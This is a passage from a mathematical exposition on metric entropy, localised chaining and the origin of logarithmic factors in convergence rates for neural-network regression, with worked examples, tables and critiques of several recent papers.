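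If the remaining integral does not depend on δ, the squared critical radius is a constant divided by n, with no logarithmic factor. The entropy bound we use determines whether the integral depends on δ.

### A cover that shrinks with the ball

Suppose that the class has a local entropy bound, $\log N(\varepsilon, F(\delta)) \le p\log(c\delta/\varepsilon)$ with $c \ge 1$. After the substitution the bound is $p\log(c/u)$, and δ has cancelled. The average of $\log(1/u)$ over the unit interval is 1, so by Jensen's inequality

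$$\int_0^1\sqrt{p\log(c/u)}\;du \le \sqrt{p\,(1+\log c)}.$$

For c = 1 the exact value of the rescaled integral is $0.886\sqrt p$, the same as for the whole class. The critical inequality becomes $\delta \ge C\sqrt{(1+\log c)\,p/n}$, so the squared critical radius is of order p/n.

Linear regression satisfies such a bound. Zhang and colleagues proved their regression theorem in Lean using covering numbers rather than the projection argument. If the data matrix has rank r, the vectors of fitted values within δ of the truth form a ball of radius δ in r dimensions, after division by $\sqrt n$. At most $(1+2R/\varepsilon)^r$ balls of radius ε are needed to cover a ball of radius R in r dimensions. For the centres, we can take as many points in the ball as possible that are all more than ε apart. Balls of radius ε/2 around them are disjoint and lie in a ball of radius R + ε/2, so comparing volumes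 limits their number. With R = δ, the entropy is at most $r\log(1+2\delta/\varepsilon)$, which depends only on the ratio of δ to ε.

This route gives the correct order but a poor constant. Zhang and colleagues' version of Dudley's bound has a factor of $24\sqrt2$ and an integral that runs up to 2δ, so it bounds the local complexity by about $80\,\delta\sqrt{r/n}$, whereas the projection argument gives $\delta\sqrt{r/n}$.

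### A cover that ignores the ball

For a class of networks, the bound we usually have is global, of the form $p\log(A/\varepsilon)$. It also holds for F(δ), which is a subset of F (moving the centres into the subset costs at most a factor of 2 in the radius). But it doesn't improve as δ shrinks. The substitution now gives

$$\log\frac{A}{\delta u} = \log\frac A\delta + \log\frac1u,$$

and the integral lies between $\sqrt{p\log(A/\delta)}$ and $\sqrt{p\,(1+\log(A/\delta))}$. Chaining reduces log(1/u) to a constant, as before, but log(A/δ) remains. Up to constants, the squared critical radius solves

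$$\delta^2 = \frac pn\,\log\frac A\delta.$$

Since δ² is roughly p/n, the logarithm is about half of log(n/p) when A is fixed, and the result is of order (p/n) log(n/p).

The table uses p = 100 parameters and n = $10^6$ observations, with A and all other constants equal to one. Its last row is for the single cover at scale 1/n.

| Method | Squared radius | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Localised integral, local entropy bound | $p/n$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
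| Localised integral, global entropy bound | $(p/n)\log(1/\delta)$ | $3.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| Single cover | $(p/n)\log n$ | $13.8\times10^{-4}$ |

In the middle row, the critical radius is about 0.02. By definition, one ball of radius 0.02 covers F(0.02), so the true entropy at that resolution is zero. The global bound is 100 log 50, about 390, because it is based on the number of balls needed to cover the whole class.

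The improvement from log n to log(n/p) rarely changes the rate. When p is proportional to n, log(n/p) is constant, but then p/n does not shrink. If p grows like $n^{1/3}$, which balances the errors for targets with slope at most 1 on the unit interval, log(n/p) is two thirds of log n. For deep networks A matters too, because log(A/δ) contains the depth part of the entropy. In the earlier example network of width 100 and depth 10, that part is 46, while log(1/δ) is 3.9.

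### What a local bound requires

A local entropy bound limits how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. Suppose that, for some constant a and every radius s, any ball of radius s in the class can be covered by at most $e^{ap}$ balls of radius s/2. Starting from F(δ) and halving the radius k times gives a cover of at most $e^{apk}$ balls of radius $2^{-k}\delta$. The entropy of F(δ) at ε is therefore at most $ap\log_2(2\delta/\varepsilon)$, which is a local bound.

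A global bound does not imply this, because it limits only the total number of balls, and a large share of them could lie near one target. If the global entropy is exactly p log(1/ε), halving the radius δ multiplies the total by $2^p$, so a typical ball of radius δ needs about $2^p$ balls of radius δ/2 to cover it, though some may need many more.

The term "local entropy" also has another use. *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions* (2026) proves that, for any bounded set, replacing global entropy with local entropy changes Dudley's integral by at most a constant factor. Both entropies measure the same set, and the local one uses neighbourhoods whose size is tied to the resolution ε. Localisation can still help in the regression argument, where we replace F with the smaller set F(δ) and need the entropy of that set.

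### Entropy that grows like a power

For larger classes, such as a whole Hölder ball, the entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$. If the entropy exponent ρ is below 2, the substitution gives

$$\int_0^1(\delta u)^{-\rho/2}\,du = \frac{\delta^{-\rho/2}}{1-\rho/2}.$$

The critical inequality is then $\delta^{-\rho/2}/\sqrt n \le \delta$ up to constants, which gives

$$\delta^2 = n^{-2/(2+\rho)}.$$

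With ρ = d/α this is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, Stone's minimax rate. Using a global bound does not worsen the rate here because power-law entropy grows much faster than logarithmic entropy as the radius shrinks. Reducing the radius from δ to δ/2 raises the entropy from $\delta^{-\rho}$ to $2^\rho\delta^{-\rho}$, so some ball of radius δ must have entropy of at least $(2^\rho-1)\,\delta^{-\rho}$ at resolution δ/2, which is the same order as the entropy of the whole class. For entropy p log(1/ε), the corresponding increase is only p log 2, while the global entropy is p log(2/δ).

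At ρ = 2 and above, the integral needs a cutoff, as it did for the whole class. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, choose one that suits the critical inequality. They fit a separate network to the k nearest neighbours of each query point, so k takes the place of n, and they start the integral at $\delta^2/8$. The leftover from all finer scales is then at most $\delta^2/2$, which uses up half of the $\delta^2$ allowed on the right-hand side. With the same cutoff and ρ = 2,

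$$\int_{\delta^2/8}^{\delta}\frac{d\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \log\frac8\delta,$$

so $\delta^2$ is of order $(\log n)/\sqrt n$. As without localisation, the logarithm comes from the integral and not from the entropy.

This logarithm can be purely an artifact. Zhang and colleagues also treat linear regression in which the absolute values of the m coefficients add up to at most R. When each column of the data matrix has length at most $\sqrt n$, they bound the entropy by a constant times $(R^2/\varepsilon^2)\log m$, so ρ = 2. The correlation with the noise is linear in the coefficients, so its largest value is R times the largest correlation with a single column or its negative. The maximum inequality for these 2m variables bounds this by $\sigma R\sqrt{2\log(2m)/n}$, which has no log n factor. Zhang and colleagues give the same order, $R\sqrt{\log m/n}$, for the rate.

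For ρ > 2 the fine scales dominate, and the integral is of order $(\delta^2)^{1-\rho/2}$. The upper limit no longer matters. Setting this equal to $\sqrt n\,\delta^2$ gives $\delta^2 = n^{-1/\rho}$, the rate that chaining gave for the whole class without localisation. For functions with slope at most 1, and with constants set to one, the rates are:

| Inputs d | Exponent ρ | Localised integral | At n = $10^6$ | Minimax rate | At n = $10^6$ |
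|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0001 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | $(\log n)\,n^{-1/2}$ | 0.014 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.032 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |

A different estimator closes the gap between the two rates. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, split the sample into three parts. They use one part to cover the class at radius $n^{-1/(2+\rho)}$ and divide it into cells, another to fit least squares within each cell, and the last to combine the fits into a weighted average. If the class contains the target and the observations are bounded, the prediction error is of order $n^{-2/(2+\rho)}$ for every ρ. If the class may not contain the target, their bound on the excess risk over the best function in the class has the same three regimes as the localised integral. They also prove that this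 second problem is harder in general when ρ > 2, so the slower rate there is not due to a weak proof.

### Why a finite number of parameters helps

The slow rate in the last row of the table does not apply to network regression, even when the targets lie in a Hölder ball with four inputs and smoothness 1, which has ρ = 4. Least squares minimises over the class of networks, not the Hölder ball, and the entropy integral of a class with p parameters converges without a cutoff, however rough the targets are. The Hölder ball affects the result only through the approximation error.

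Suppose that p parameters achieve a squared approximation error of order $p^{-2\alpha/d}$. Leaving out the logarithm, we minimise

$$p^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac pn,$$

and $p = n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ gives the minimax rate for every α and d. With four inputs, smoothness 1 and n = $10^6$, this means 10,000 parameters, and both terms are 0.01. The critical radius is then about 0.1, so the relevant scales run from δ = 0.1 to δ² = 0.01. Over that range the entropy of the Hölder ball rises from $10^4$ to $10^8$, and that of the networks only from about 23,000 to 46,000. The two classes are about equally rich at the resolution that the data can support, but the network class has far fewer fine details with which to fit noise.

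This depends on counting parameters. Bounds based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices typically have ρ = 2 instead, whatever the number of parameters. For bounds that count parameters, the remaining obstacle is the logarithm from the global bound, and removing it requires a local bound for a nonlinear class.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, state exactly what such a bound would have to say for one architecture. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns functions of one variable and combines them, for example as

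$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} g_q\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d \psi_{qj}(x_j)\Big).$$

The inner functions $\psi_{qj}$ and outer functions $g_q$ are splines (piecewise polynomials) with k evenly spaced breakpoints. Liu and colleagues also allow products in place of the inner sums. If Q, d and the spline order are fixed, the number of coefficients, p, is proportional to k.

They assume that the target has the same structure, with components of smoothness α, and that all components and their slopes obey fixed bounds. The approximation error is then of order $k^{-2\alpha}$, and the entropy is at most about p log(A/ε), where A does not depend on k. A standard theorem turns this into a stochastic error of order p log n/n. Balancing the two gives

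$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

The exponent does not contain d, because the assumed structure reduces the problem to functions of one variable. For α = 2 and n = $10^6$, with constants set to one, the rate is 0.00013 with the logarithm and 0.000016 without it.

If we fix every outer function to be the identity, the class becomes a linear space, and the stochastic error is of order p/n. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the logarithm to the nonlinearity of the class. They do not know whether it can be removed in general, but their Proposition 1 removes it under an extra assumption. The assumption is that, for some constant C and all ε < δ,

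$$\log N(\varepsilon, F(\delta)) \le C\,p\,\log(\delta/\varepsilon),$$

where F(δ) contains the networks within mean-square distance δ of the target and the covering balls are in the supremum norm. The proof is the substitution above, which gives a squared critical radius of order p/n. With k of order $n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$, the error has the exact minimax rate.

As written, the assumption is too strong. Its right-hand side tends to zero as ε approaches δ, so a single supremum-norm ball of radius slightly less than δ would have to cover F(δ). This fails even for linear splines. If the target is zero, F(δ) contains both a spike of height of order $\sqrt k\,\delta$ over one breakpoint interval and the negative of that spike, and no ball of radius δ contains both. Adding a constant inside the logarithm, as in log(cδ/ε), fixes the assumption. A volume comparison shows that linear splines satisfy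 the corrected version, and the conclusion of Proposition 1 changes only by a constant.

### Nearby functions with distant weights

How could one prove a local bound for a nonlinear class? Liu and colleagues suggest showing that the map from coefficients to functions is bi-Lipschitz, which means that distances between functions and distances between coefficient vectors are the same up to constant factors. They have proved the upper half,

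$$\|f_\theta - f_{\theta'}\|_\infty \le \kappa\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_\infty,$$

so nearby coefficients give nearby functions, and a grid of coefficients covers the class. The lower half would say that nearby functions have nearby coefficients. Every network in F(δ) would then have coefficients within a constant times δ of those of some fixed network. A grid with spacing of order ε over that small region has about $(c\delta/\varepsilon)^p$ points, which is the local bound. Without the lower half, the coefficients of functions near the target may lie anywhere in the allowed region. The grid must then cover the whole region, and the count goes back to $(A/\varepsilon)^p$.

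The lower half is false as stated, because different coefficients can produce the same function. Liu and colleagues list several ways this can happen, even when every component has mean zero. Multiplying all inner functions of a unit by a number $a$ and replacing $g_q(t)$ by $g_q(t/a)$ leaves the function unchanged. For $a = -1$, the new coefficients also satisfy all the bounds on the class. If two outer functions are the identity, the function depends only on the sums $\psi_{1j}+\psi_{2j}$, which can be split in infinitely many ways.

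These ambiguities differ in seriousness. Changes of sign produce at most $2^Q$ copies of each network, so covering all the copies adds at most Q log 2 to the entropy. Fixing the size of the inner functions removes the scale factor. The splitting is harder to handle because it occurs only for special outer functions, for which whole families of coefficients give the same function. Liu and colleagues say that the lower half would have to hold after identifying all coefficients that give the same function, and they leave open whether it does.

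The lower half is sufficient for a local bound but not necessary. One counterexample is the class of functions $a\,|x-b|$ on the unit interval, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 and a target of zero. When $a = 0$, every $b$ gives the same function, so the lower half fails. But a function in F(δ) must have $a \le 3.5\,\delta$, so changing $b$ by η changes the function by at most 3.5δη. A spacing of order ε/δ is therefore fine enough for $b$, and the number of grid points is of order $(\delta/\varepsilon)^2$. The class has a local bound with p = 2, even though it is nonlinear and its parameters are not identifiable.

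For ReLU networks the local bound itself can fail. Three hidden units can produce the hat function

$$h(x) = \max(0,\, w-|x-a|),$$

with 10 parameters and no weight above 2 in absolute value. Its root mean square on the unit interval is $\sqrt{2w^3/3}$. Let the target again be zero. For δ = 0.001, hats of norm δ have w of about 0.011, and 43 of them fit side by side without overlapping. Any two are $\sqrt2\,\delta$ apart, so each needs its own ball of radius δ/2. For δ = $10^{-6}$, about 4,400 fit. A local bound would allow at most $(2c)^{10}$ balls at this resolution, whatever the value of δ, while the number of hats grows without limit as δ shrinks. The difference from $a\,|x-b|$ is that a hat can become small by becoming narrow, and its position still matters.

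An entropy integral is only an upper bound, so the failure of a local bound does not prove that the prediction error contains a logarithm. It also does not prove that the local entropy is of size p log(1/δ). In this example, the hats contribute only about ⅔ log(1/δ) to the local entropy, not 10 log(1/δ).

### Global bounds inside local balls

Many recent proofs localise the class but still use its global entropy. For example, *Statistical Spatially Inhomogeneous Diffusion Inference* (2023) uses Schmidt-Hieber's entropy bound for sparse networks in a localised Dudley argument, and the logarithm in that bound contains 1/ε but not the radius.

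Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, do the same for a class of generative models. Flow matching trains a network by least squares to predict the velocity at which random noise should move to become a sample from the data distribution. They localise the excess losses by their mean square and bound the entropy of every localised class by p log(1 + A/ε), with the same A for all radii. They also start the integral at a scale of order 1/n and replace the integrand by its value there, so they obtain log n rather than log(1/δ). In the example with 100 parameters, log n is 13.8 and log(1/δ) is 3.9.

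For bounded data and a fixed architecture, their statistical error is of order $p \log n/n$ plus a multiple of the approximation error. Their theorem for sub-Gaussian data has a second logarithm because they truncate the data at a radius whose square grows like $\log n$, and the bound is proportional to the squared slope of the loss on the truncated region. The total is of order $p(\log n)^2/n$ in fixed dimension, and the notation $\widetilde O(1/n)$ omits both logarithms. Their main improvement, which does not depend on these factors, is to reduce the number of samples needed for a root-mean-square velocity error of $\varepsilon$ from order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in earlier work to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms and the approximation error, provided that training finds the exact minimiser.

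In the case of low-rank adaptation, a local bound is within reach. This method fine-tunes a large model by adding a matrix of low rank r to a frozen weight matrix, here of size m × m, so about 2rm parameters change. The abstract of Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, announces an upper bound of order rm/n on the excess risk, but the theorem has rm log n/n. The proof covers the matrices of rank at most r and Frobenius norm at most R (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries), with entropy

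$$(2rm+r)\,\log\frac{9R\sqrt r}{\varepsilon}.$$

It then uses this bound for the localised class, with R unchanged.

Arunan conjectures that a chaining argument would remove the logarithm. But the proof already uses Dudley's integral, and as long as R stays in the entropy bound, even the full integral leaves log(R/δ). What it needs is a cover that shrinks with the ball, and the algebra of low-rank matrices provides one. The difference of two matrices of rank r has rank at most 2r. If it also has Frobenius norm at most δ, Arunan's own covering lemma applies with 2r and δ in place of r and R. The factor $\sqrt r$ is avoidable too, by covering the singular vectors in operator norm, so the local entropy is at most

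$$(4rm+2r)\,\log\frac{9\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Rescaling the integral by the radius removes the log n factor whenever distances between predictors are comparable to Frobenius distances between matrices. Arunan's example of linear regression on Gaussian matrices has this property once n is large enough compared with rm, and the paper cites a bound of order rm/n for a related estimator in that setting. For a general pretrained model, the paper's assumptions do not guarantee this property, because two different low-rank matrices may give almost the same predictions.

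Two other steps in the paper need correction. The localisation theorem requires the differences from the target to form a star-shaped class, and Arunan justifies this by noting that shrinking a matrix towards zero preserves its rank. But the theorem requires shrinking towards the target's matrix, which can raise the rank. For example, the midpoint of the rank-one matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) is half the identity, which has rank two. Taking the star hull would repair the step and add only about one parameter. The paper also states its lower bound, of order $rm/n$, for targets of any smaller rank $r^*$, but another of its theorems gives an estimator with error of order $r^*m/n$ up to logarithms. Both can hold only if $r$ and $r^*$ are of the same order up to logarithms, so the claim of matching bounds makes sense only in that case.

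## Which steps put the logarithms into deep-network rates?

Rates for deep networks carry up to eight logarithmic factors, and the global entropy bound accounts for only one of them. To find the others, compare the size of the network class with the size of the class of targets. For a Hölder ball of smoothness α in d variables, let

$$N = n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

At the accuracy of the minimax rate, the metric entropy of the ball is of order N. Splitting the input cube into N small pieces, with a polynomial on each, is accurate enough, so the targets need only a constant amount of entropy per piece. The stochastic error of a network fit is roughly

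$$\frac{B^2}{n}\times(\text{number of weights})\times(\text{entropy per weight}),$$

where B bounds the values that the proof has to handle. If B is constant and the product of the other two factors is of order N, the result is N/n, which is the minimax rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Any logarithm by which the product exceeds N, or by which $B^2$ grows, appears in the rate.

Schmidt-Hieber, as well as Kohler and Langer, also treat targets composed of simpler functions. For a sum of d functions of one variable, for example, the rate has the same exponent as for a single function of one variable, regardless of the number of inputs. Composition changes the exponent but not the number of logarithms, so the count below uses ordinary smooth targets.

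### Multiplication requires depth

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so it can only approximate a polynomial of degree two or more. The standard constructions first approximate squares. Kohler and Langer start from the tooth function on the unit interval, $g(x)=2x$ up to 1/2 and $g(x)=2(1-x)$ beyond it, which takes three ReLU units. Composing g with itself s times gives a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and

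$$S_R(x) = x-\sum_{s=1}^R\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s}$$

is the piecewise linear function that agrees with $x^2$ at $2^R+1$ evenly spaced points. Its error is at most $4^{-(R+1)}$. Each further layer composes the tooth once more and divides the error bound by four, so nine layers bring it below $10^{-6}$. Products follow from squares, because $xy=\tfrac14\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big)$.

If the error has to shrink like a power of 1/n, this method needs a depth of order log n. It also needs extra weights. Schmidt-Hieber approximates the target by a local Taylor polynomial on each of about N pieces. For an accuracy parameter R, his network has depth of order R, at most order NR non-zero weights, none larger than 1, and an error of at most a constant times

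$$N\,2^{-R}+N^{-\alpha/d}.$$

He takes $R = \log_2 n$, which makes the first term smaller than the second. The number of weights is then of order $N \log n$ instead of $N$, because each piece has its own multiplications.

### Three logarithms for sparse networks

Let S again be the number of non-zero weights. Schmidt-Hieber covers the class once, at radius 1/n. With S non-zero weights, at most S units in a layer can matter, and he removes the rest before counting. The stochastic error is then of order

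$$\frac Sn\,\big(L\log S+\log n\big).$$

With S of order N log n and L of order log n, this equals

$$\frac Nn\,\log n\,\big(\log^2 n+\log n\big),$$

and the leading term has three logarithms. The first comes from the extra weights. The other two come from the depth part of the entropy, where L contributes one and log S the other. The logarithm for the covering precision adds to a larger term and drops out of the rate.

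For a target of smoothness 1 on the unit interval and n = $10^6$, N = 100. The theorem requires at least 40 hidden layers, and with constants set to one the network has 1,380 non-zero weights. Schmidt-Hieber's entropy bound is then about 655 per weight. Depth accounts for nearly all of that, and the precision term log n for only 14. Covering the class at radius 1/10 instead of $10^{-6}$ would hardly change the bound.

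Truncation adds no logarithmic factor in Schmidt-Hieber's proof, because he fixes a bound on the networks' values that does not grow with n, and his inequality holds for normal noise without requiring bounded observations.

For any depth L between order log n and order N, the bound gives the rate $(N/n)\,L\log^2n$. This worsens as L grows, so the best choice is the smallest depth that the approximation theorem allows. Schmidt-Hieber calls the factor $L\log^2n$ "likely an artifact of the proof", and his lower bound for the same targets has no logarithm. Counting the same networks more carefully would not help much, because without the bound on the output, Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound for sparse networks also has order $N\log^3n$ for these values of S and L once the networks are large enough. Removing the logarithms requires a different class or an argument that uses the bound on the output.

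For smoothness 1 in one variable, a single hidden layer is enough. With N units, it can interpolate the target at N + 1 evenly spaced points without multiplication. The network has about 3N weights, each contributing entropy of order log n, so the single-scale inequality gives $(\log n)\,n^{-2/3}$. In this case, two of the three logarithms come from using a deep network, and the third comes from covering each weight to a precision that is a power of 1/n.

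### Localisation in rounds

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, allow arbitrarily large weights, so they use the pseudo-dimension, P, and localise step by step. The observations and the target lie between −B and B, and the fitted networks between −2B and 2B, so the localisation starts with the estimator at most 3B from the target.

Suppose that we already know this distance to be at most r. If r is above the critical radius, then with high probability every network within r of the target is also within 2r of it on the sample. Dudley's integral for these networks can stop at 2r, and it bounds their Rademacher complexity by a constant times $r\sqrt{P\log n/n}$. Their excess losses have a variance of at most a constant times $r^2$, so the fluctuations around the expected value are also proportional to r, apart from a term of order 1/n. Writing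 A for the approximation error and $v=\sqrt{P\log n/n}$, and leaving out the smaller terms, we get a new radius with

$$r_{\text{new}}^2\le C\,(r\,v+A^2).$$

Without the constant and the approximation error, the new radius is the geometric mean of r and v, so repeated rounds bring it down towards v, where the squared radius is P log n/n. Inserting the bound on P by Bartlett and colleagues gives, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

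$$\|\hat f-f_0\|^2\le C\left(\frac{pL\log p}{n}\,\log n+\frac{\log\log n+t}{n}+A^2\right).$$

The log log n comes from applying the bound at about log n radii at once, and it is negligible here. The same proof covers logistic regression and other losses that have a bounded slope and are roughly quadratic near the target.

Although the proof uses both localisation and chaining, the factor log n survives. For a cover of radius ε on the sample, Farrell and colleagues use an entropy bound of

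$$P\log\frac{2eBn}{\varepsilon P},$$

which is a global bound, the same for every localised class.

The constants are also large. For least squares with B = 1, tracking them through the proof gives a factor of about $2.8\times10^{10}$ in front of the squared critical radius, not counting the constant in the pseudo-dimension bound.

### Eight logarithms and a slower exponent

For fully connected networks, Farrell and colleagues choose a width of order $n^{d/(2(\alpha+d))}\log^2n$ and a depth of order log n. The number of weights is of order $W^2L$, so

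$$pL\log p\,\log n\;\approx\;W^2L^2\log p\,\log n\;\approx\;n^{d/(\alpha+d)}\,\log^8n.$$

Squaring the width produces four of the eight logarithms and squaring the depth two more. The last two are log p, from the pseudo-dimension, and the log n for precision. After division by n, the rate is

$$n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d)}\,\log^8n.$$

The exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+d)$ is smaller than the minimax exponent $2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)$. For $\alpha=d=1$, the two rates are $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-2/3}$, or 0.001 and 0.0001 at a million observations. This loss comes from the approximation theorem, not from localisation. Farrell and colleagues use Dmitry Yarotsky's construction, a sparse network that needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ weights, up to logarithms, for an error of $\varepsilon$. A fully connected network that contains the sparse one has a width of about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ and therefore about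 $\varepsilon^{-2d/\alpha}$ weights. The approximation doesn't use most of these weights, but the complexity bound counts them all. Balancing $\varepsilon^2$ against $\varepsilon^{-2d/\alpha}/n$ gives $\varepsilon^2=n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$.

The width has two logarithmic factors for a similar reason. Up to constants, it equals the number of weights in the sparse network times its depth, which leaves enough room to pass intermediate results through the layers.

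If the class contains only networks with Yarotsky's own architecture, p is of order N log n and L of order log n. The bound then has the minimax exponent and $\log^4n$. Farrell and colleagues consider this result mainly theoretical, because the architecture is artificial. They also treat fully connected networks of fixed width 2d + 10 for targets of smoothness 1. There the depth is of order $n^{d/(2(2+d))}$, the product pL is of order N, and the rate is

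$$n^{-2/(2+d)}\,\log^2n.$$

The slower exponent is often good enough for the paper's purpose, which is to estimate average treatment effects. The network is only a first step, and the second step requires its root mean square error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so the prediction error has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The theorem for fully connected networks guarantees this for large enough $n$ when α is greater than d, whatever power of log n multiplies the rate.

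The logarithms are harder to ignore in a finite sample. One of their applications uses data on about 300,000 customers, and they fit networks with one to three hidden layers of at most 100 units. With α = d and the constant set to one, the theorem would give a width of about 3,700, which includes a factor of 159 from $\log^2n$.

### Six logarithms for fully connected networks

Kohler and Langer recover the minimax exponent by using all the weights. Two neighbouring layers of width $m^d$ have $m^{2d}$ connections, and their construction stores the target's derivatives in the weights of these connections. It divides the input cube into $m^d$ coarse cubes and each of those into $m^d$ fine ones. The first layers find the coarse cube that contains the input and pass on the derivatives for all the fine cubes inside it. The next layers select the fine cube that contains the input, and the remaining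 layers compute the Taylor polynomial for that cube. The side of a fine cube is of order $m^{-2}$, so the error is of order $m^{-2\alpha}$, and a network of width $m^d$ achieves the accuracy of a piecewise polynomial with $m^{2d}$ pieces.

With $m^{2d}$ of order N, the width is of order $\sqrt N$ and the depth of order log n, so there are about N log n weights. The weights are unbounded, and the proof again uses the pseudo-dimension. The entropy is of order

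$$W^2L^2\,\log(W^2L)\,\log n,$$

where $L^2$ contributes two logarithms, and the pseudo-dimension and the precision one each. That makes four.

The other two logarithms come from truncation. Kohler and Langer assume that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{cY^2}$ is finite for some c > 0, which allows normal noise, and they clip the fitted network at a level proportional to log n. Their general error bound multiplies the entropy by the square of this level. A fixed level would be enough for a target with known bounds, but a proof that treats squared loss as a bounded loss must also control the noisy observations, and the largest of n observations grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Clipping at that order would probably be enough for the same argument and would remove one of the two logarithms. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem has neither because it deals with the normal noise separately.

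The approximation error in this proof also contains $\log^2n$. Kohler and Langer let the cube containing the inputs grow slowly with n, and their approximation bound gets worse as the cube grows. Since they assume that the inputs are bounded, a fixed cube would suffice. These two logarithms do not add to the six, because the approximation error and the stochastic error are separate terms and the larger one determines the rate.

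A second version of the theorem keeps the width fixed and takes a depth of order $\sqrt N\log n$. Its rate has the same six logarithms, but two of them look unnecessary, because the approximation theorem behind it needs a depth of only order $\sqrt N$. With that depth, $L^2$ is of order $N$ and the rate has $\log^4n$.

Farrell and colleagues pointed out that a better approximation theorem would improve their rates without any change to their argument. Kohler and Langer proved such a theorem. Using their wide construction in the general bound for bounded observations gives the minimax exponent with $\log^4n$. Using their deep construction gives the same exponent with $\log^2n$ for every smoothness they treat. Combining the two existing proofs therefore removes four of the six logarithms, but requires the assumption that observations are bounded.

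The table lists the power of log n that each step contributes. "Approximation" refers to the number of weights, "depth" to the additional factor L in the entropy, and "size" to the logarithm of the width or of the number of weights. The last column is the total logarithmic factor for n = $10^6$.

| Result | Approximation | Depth | Size | Precision | Truncation | Total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
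| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2,600 |
| Kohler and Langer, wide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 million |
| Kohler and Langer, fixed width | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 million |
| Farrell and colleagues, fully connected | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.3 billion |
| Farrell and colleagues, sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 36,000 |
| Farrell and colleagues, fixed width | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 190 |
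| Ou and Bölcskei, fixed width | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The precision column is zero only where the weights are at most 1, because precision then adds to the depth part instead of multiplying it.

### How bounded weights absorb the last two logarithms

For smoothness 1 in one variable, the last two rows describe nearly the same networks, with fixed width and a depth of order $n^{1/6}$. However, Ou and Bölcskei limit the weights to $[-1, 1]$ and clip the output at 1.

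As in the calculation at the start, this depth gives a squared approximation error of order $n^{-2/3}$, and the stochastic error has the same order if the entropy is of order $L^2$.

The entropy bound also contains a precision term, however. They choose the depth so that the squared approximation error is at most $\tfrac1{16}n^{-2/3}$, and they cover the class at that radius. With fixed width and K = 1, the entropy is then at most a constant times

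$$L\,\Big(L+\log\big(16\,n^{2/3}\big)\Big).$$

The logarithm is added to L, which is a power of n. Since the logarithm is less than $3\,n^{1/6}$ for every n, the sum in the bracket is of order $n^{1/6}$ and the entropy is of order $n^{1/3}$.

By the single-scale inequality, the expected prediction error is at most a constant times

$$n^{-2/3}+\frac{n^{1/3}+1}{n},$$

which is of order $n^{-2/3}$. The constant depends only on the noise level.

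The absorption happens slowly. With all constants set to one, $n^{1/6}$ is 10 at a million observations while $\log n$ is 13.8, and it overtakes $\log n$ only at about 24 million. This delay can affect only the constant, whereas an extra factor of $\log n$ would grow without limit. The ratio of $L(L+\log n)$ to $n^{1/3}$ is $1+n^{-1/6}\log n$, which never exceeds 3.3 and tends to 1.

The proof uses neither chaining nor localised entropy. They would not improve the rate, because they reduce only the precision term, which is no longer the larger one. The important step is the approximation theorem of Ou and colleagues, which keeps every weight at most 1. Kohler and Langer's deep networks also have an error of order $L^{-2}$ for these targets, but their theorem doesn't limit the weights.

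The rate depends on how large the weights may be. If the limit K is any constant, the depth part remains of order L and the rate does not change. If K grows like a power of n, the depth part is of order L log n, the entropy is of order $L^2\log n$, and one logarithm returns to the rate. Weights as large as $2^L$ raise the entropy to order $L^3$, and balancing $L^{-4}$ against $L^3/n$ gives a rate of only $n^{-4/7}$. With no limit on the weights, the bound through the pseudo-dimension avoids this loss in the exponent but has two logarithms, as in the result of Farrell and colleagues.

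Farrell and colleagues had already obtained the rate $(\log n)^2\,n^{-2/3}$ in one variable, although for bounded observations rather than normal noise. This qualifies Ou and Bölcskei's description of $(\log n)^6\,n^{-2/3}$ as the best rate known before theirs for estimating Lipschitz functions with deep networks.

### A test for the size of the class

Ou and Bölcskei turn the argument into a general condition, which also applies to classes other than networks. Let $\kappa^2$ be the optimal prediction error for a class of targets, and let ε be the largest distance from any target to the fitted class F. Least squares over F reaches the optimal rate if the functions are uniformly bounded and two ratios stay bounded as n grows:

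$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\kappa^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log N(\varepsilon^2,F)+1}{\text{metric entropy of the targets at radius }\kappa}.$$

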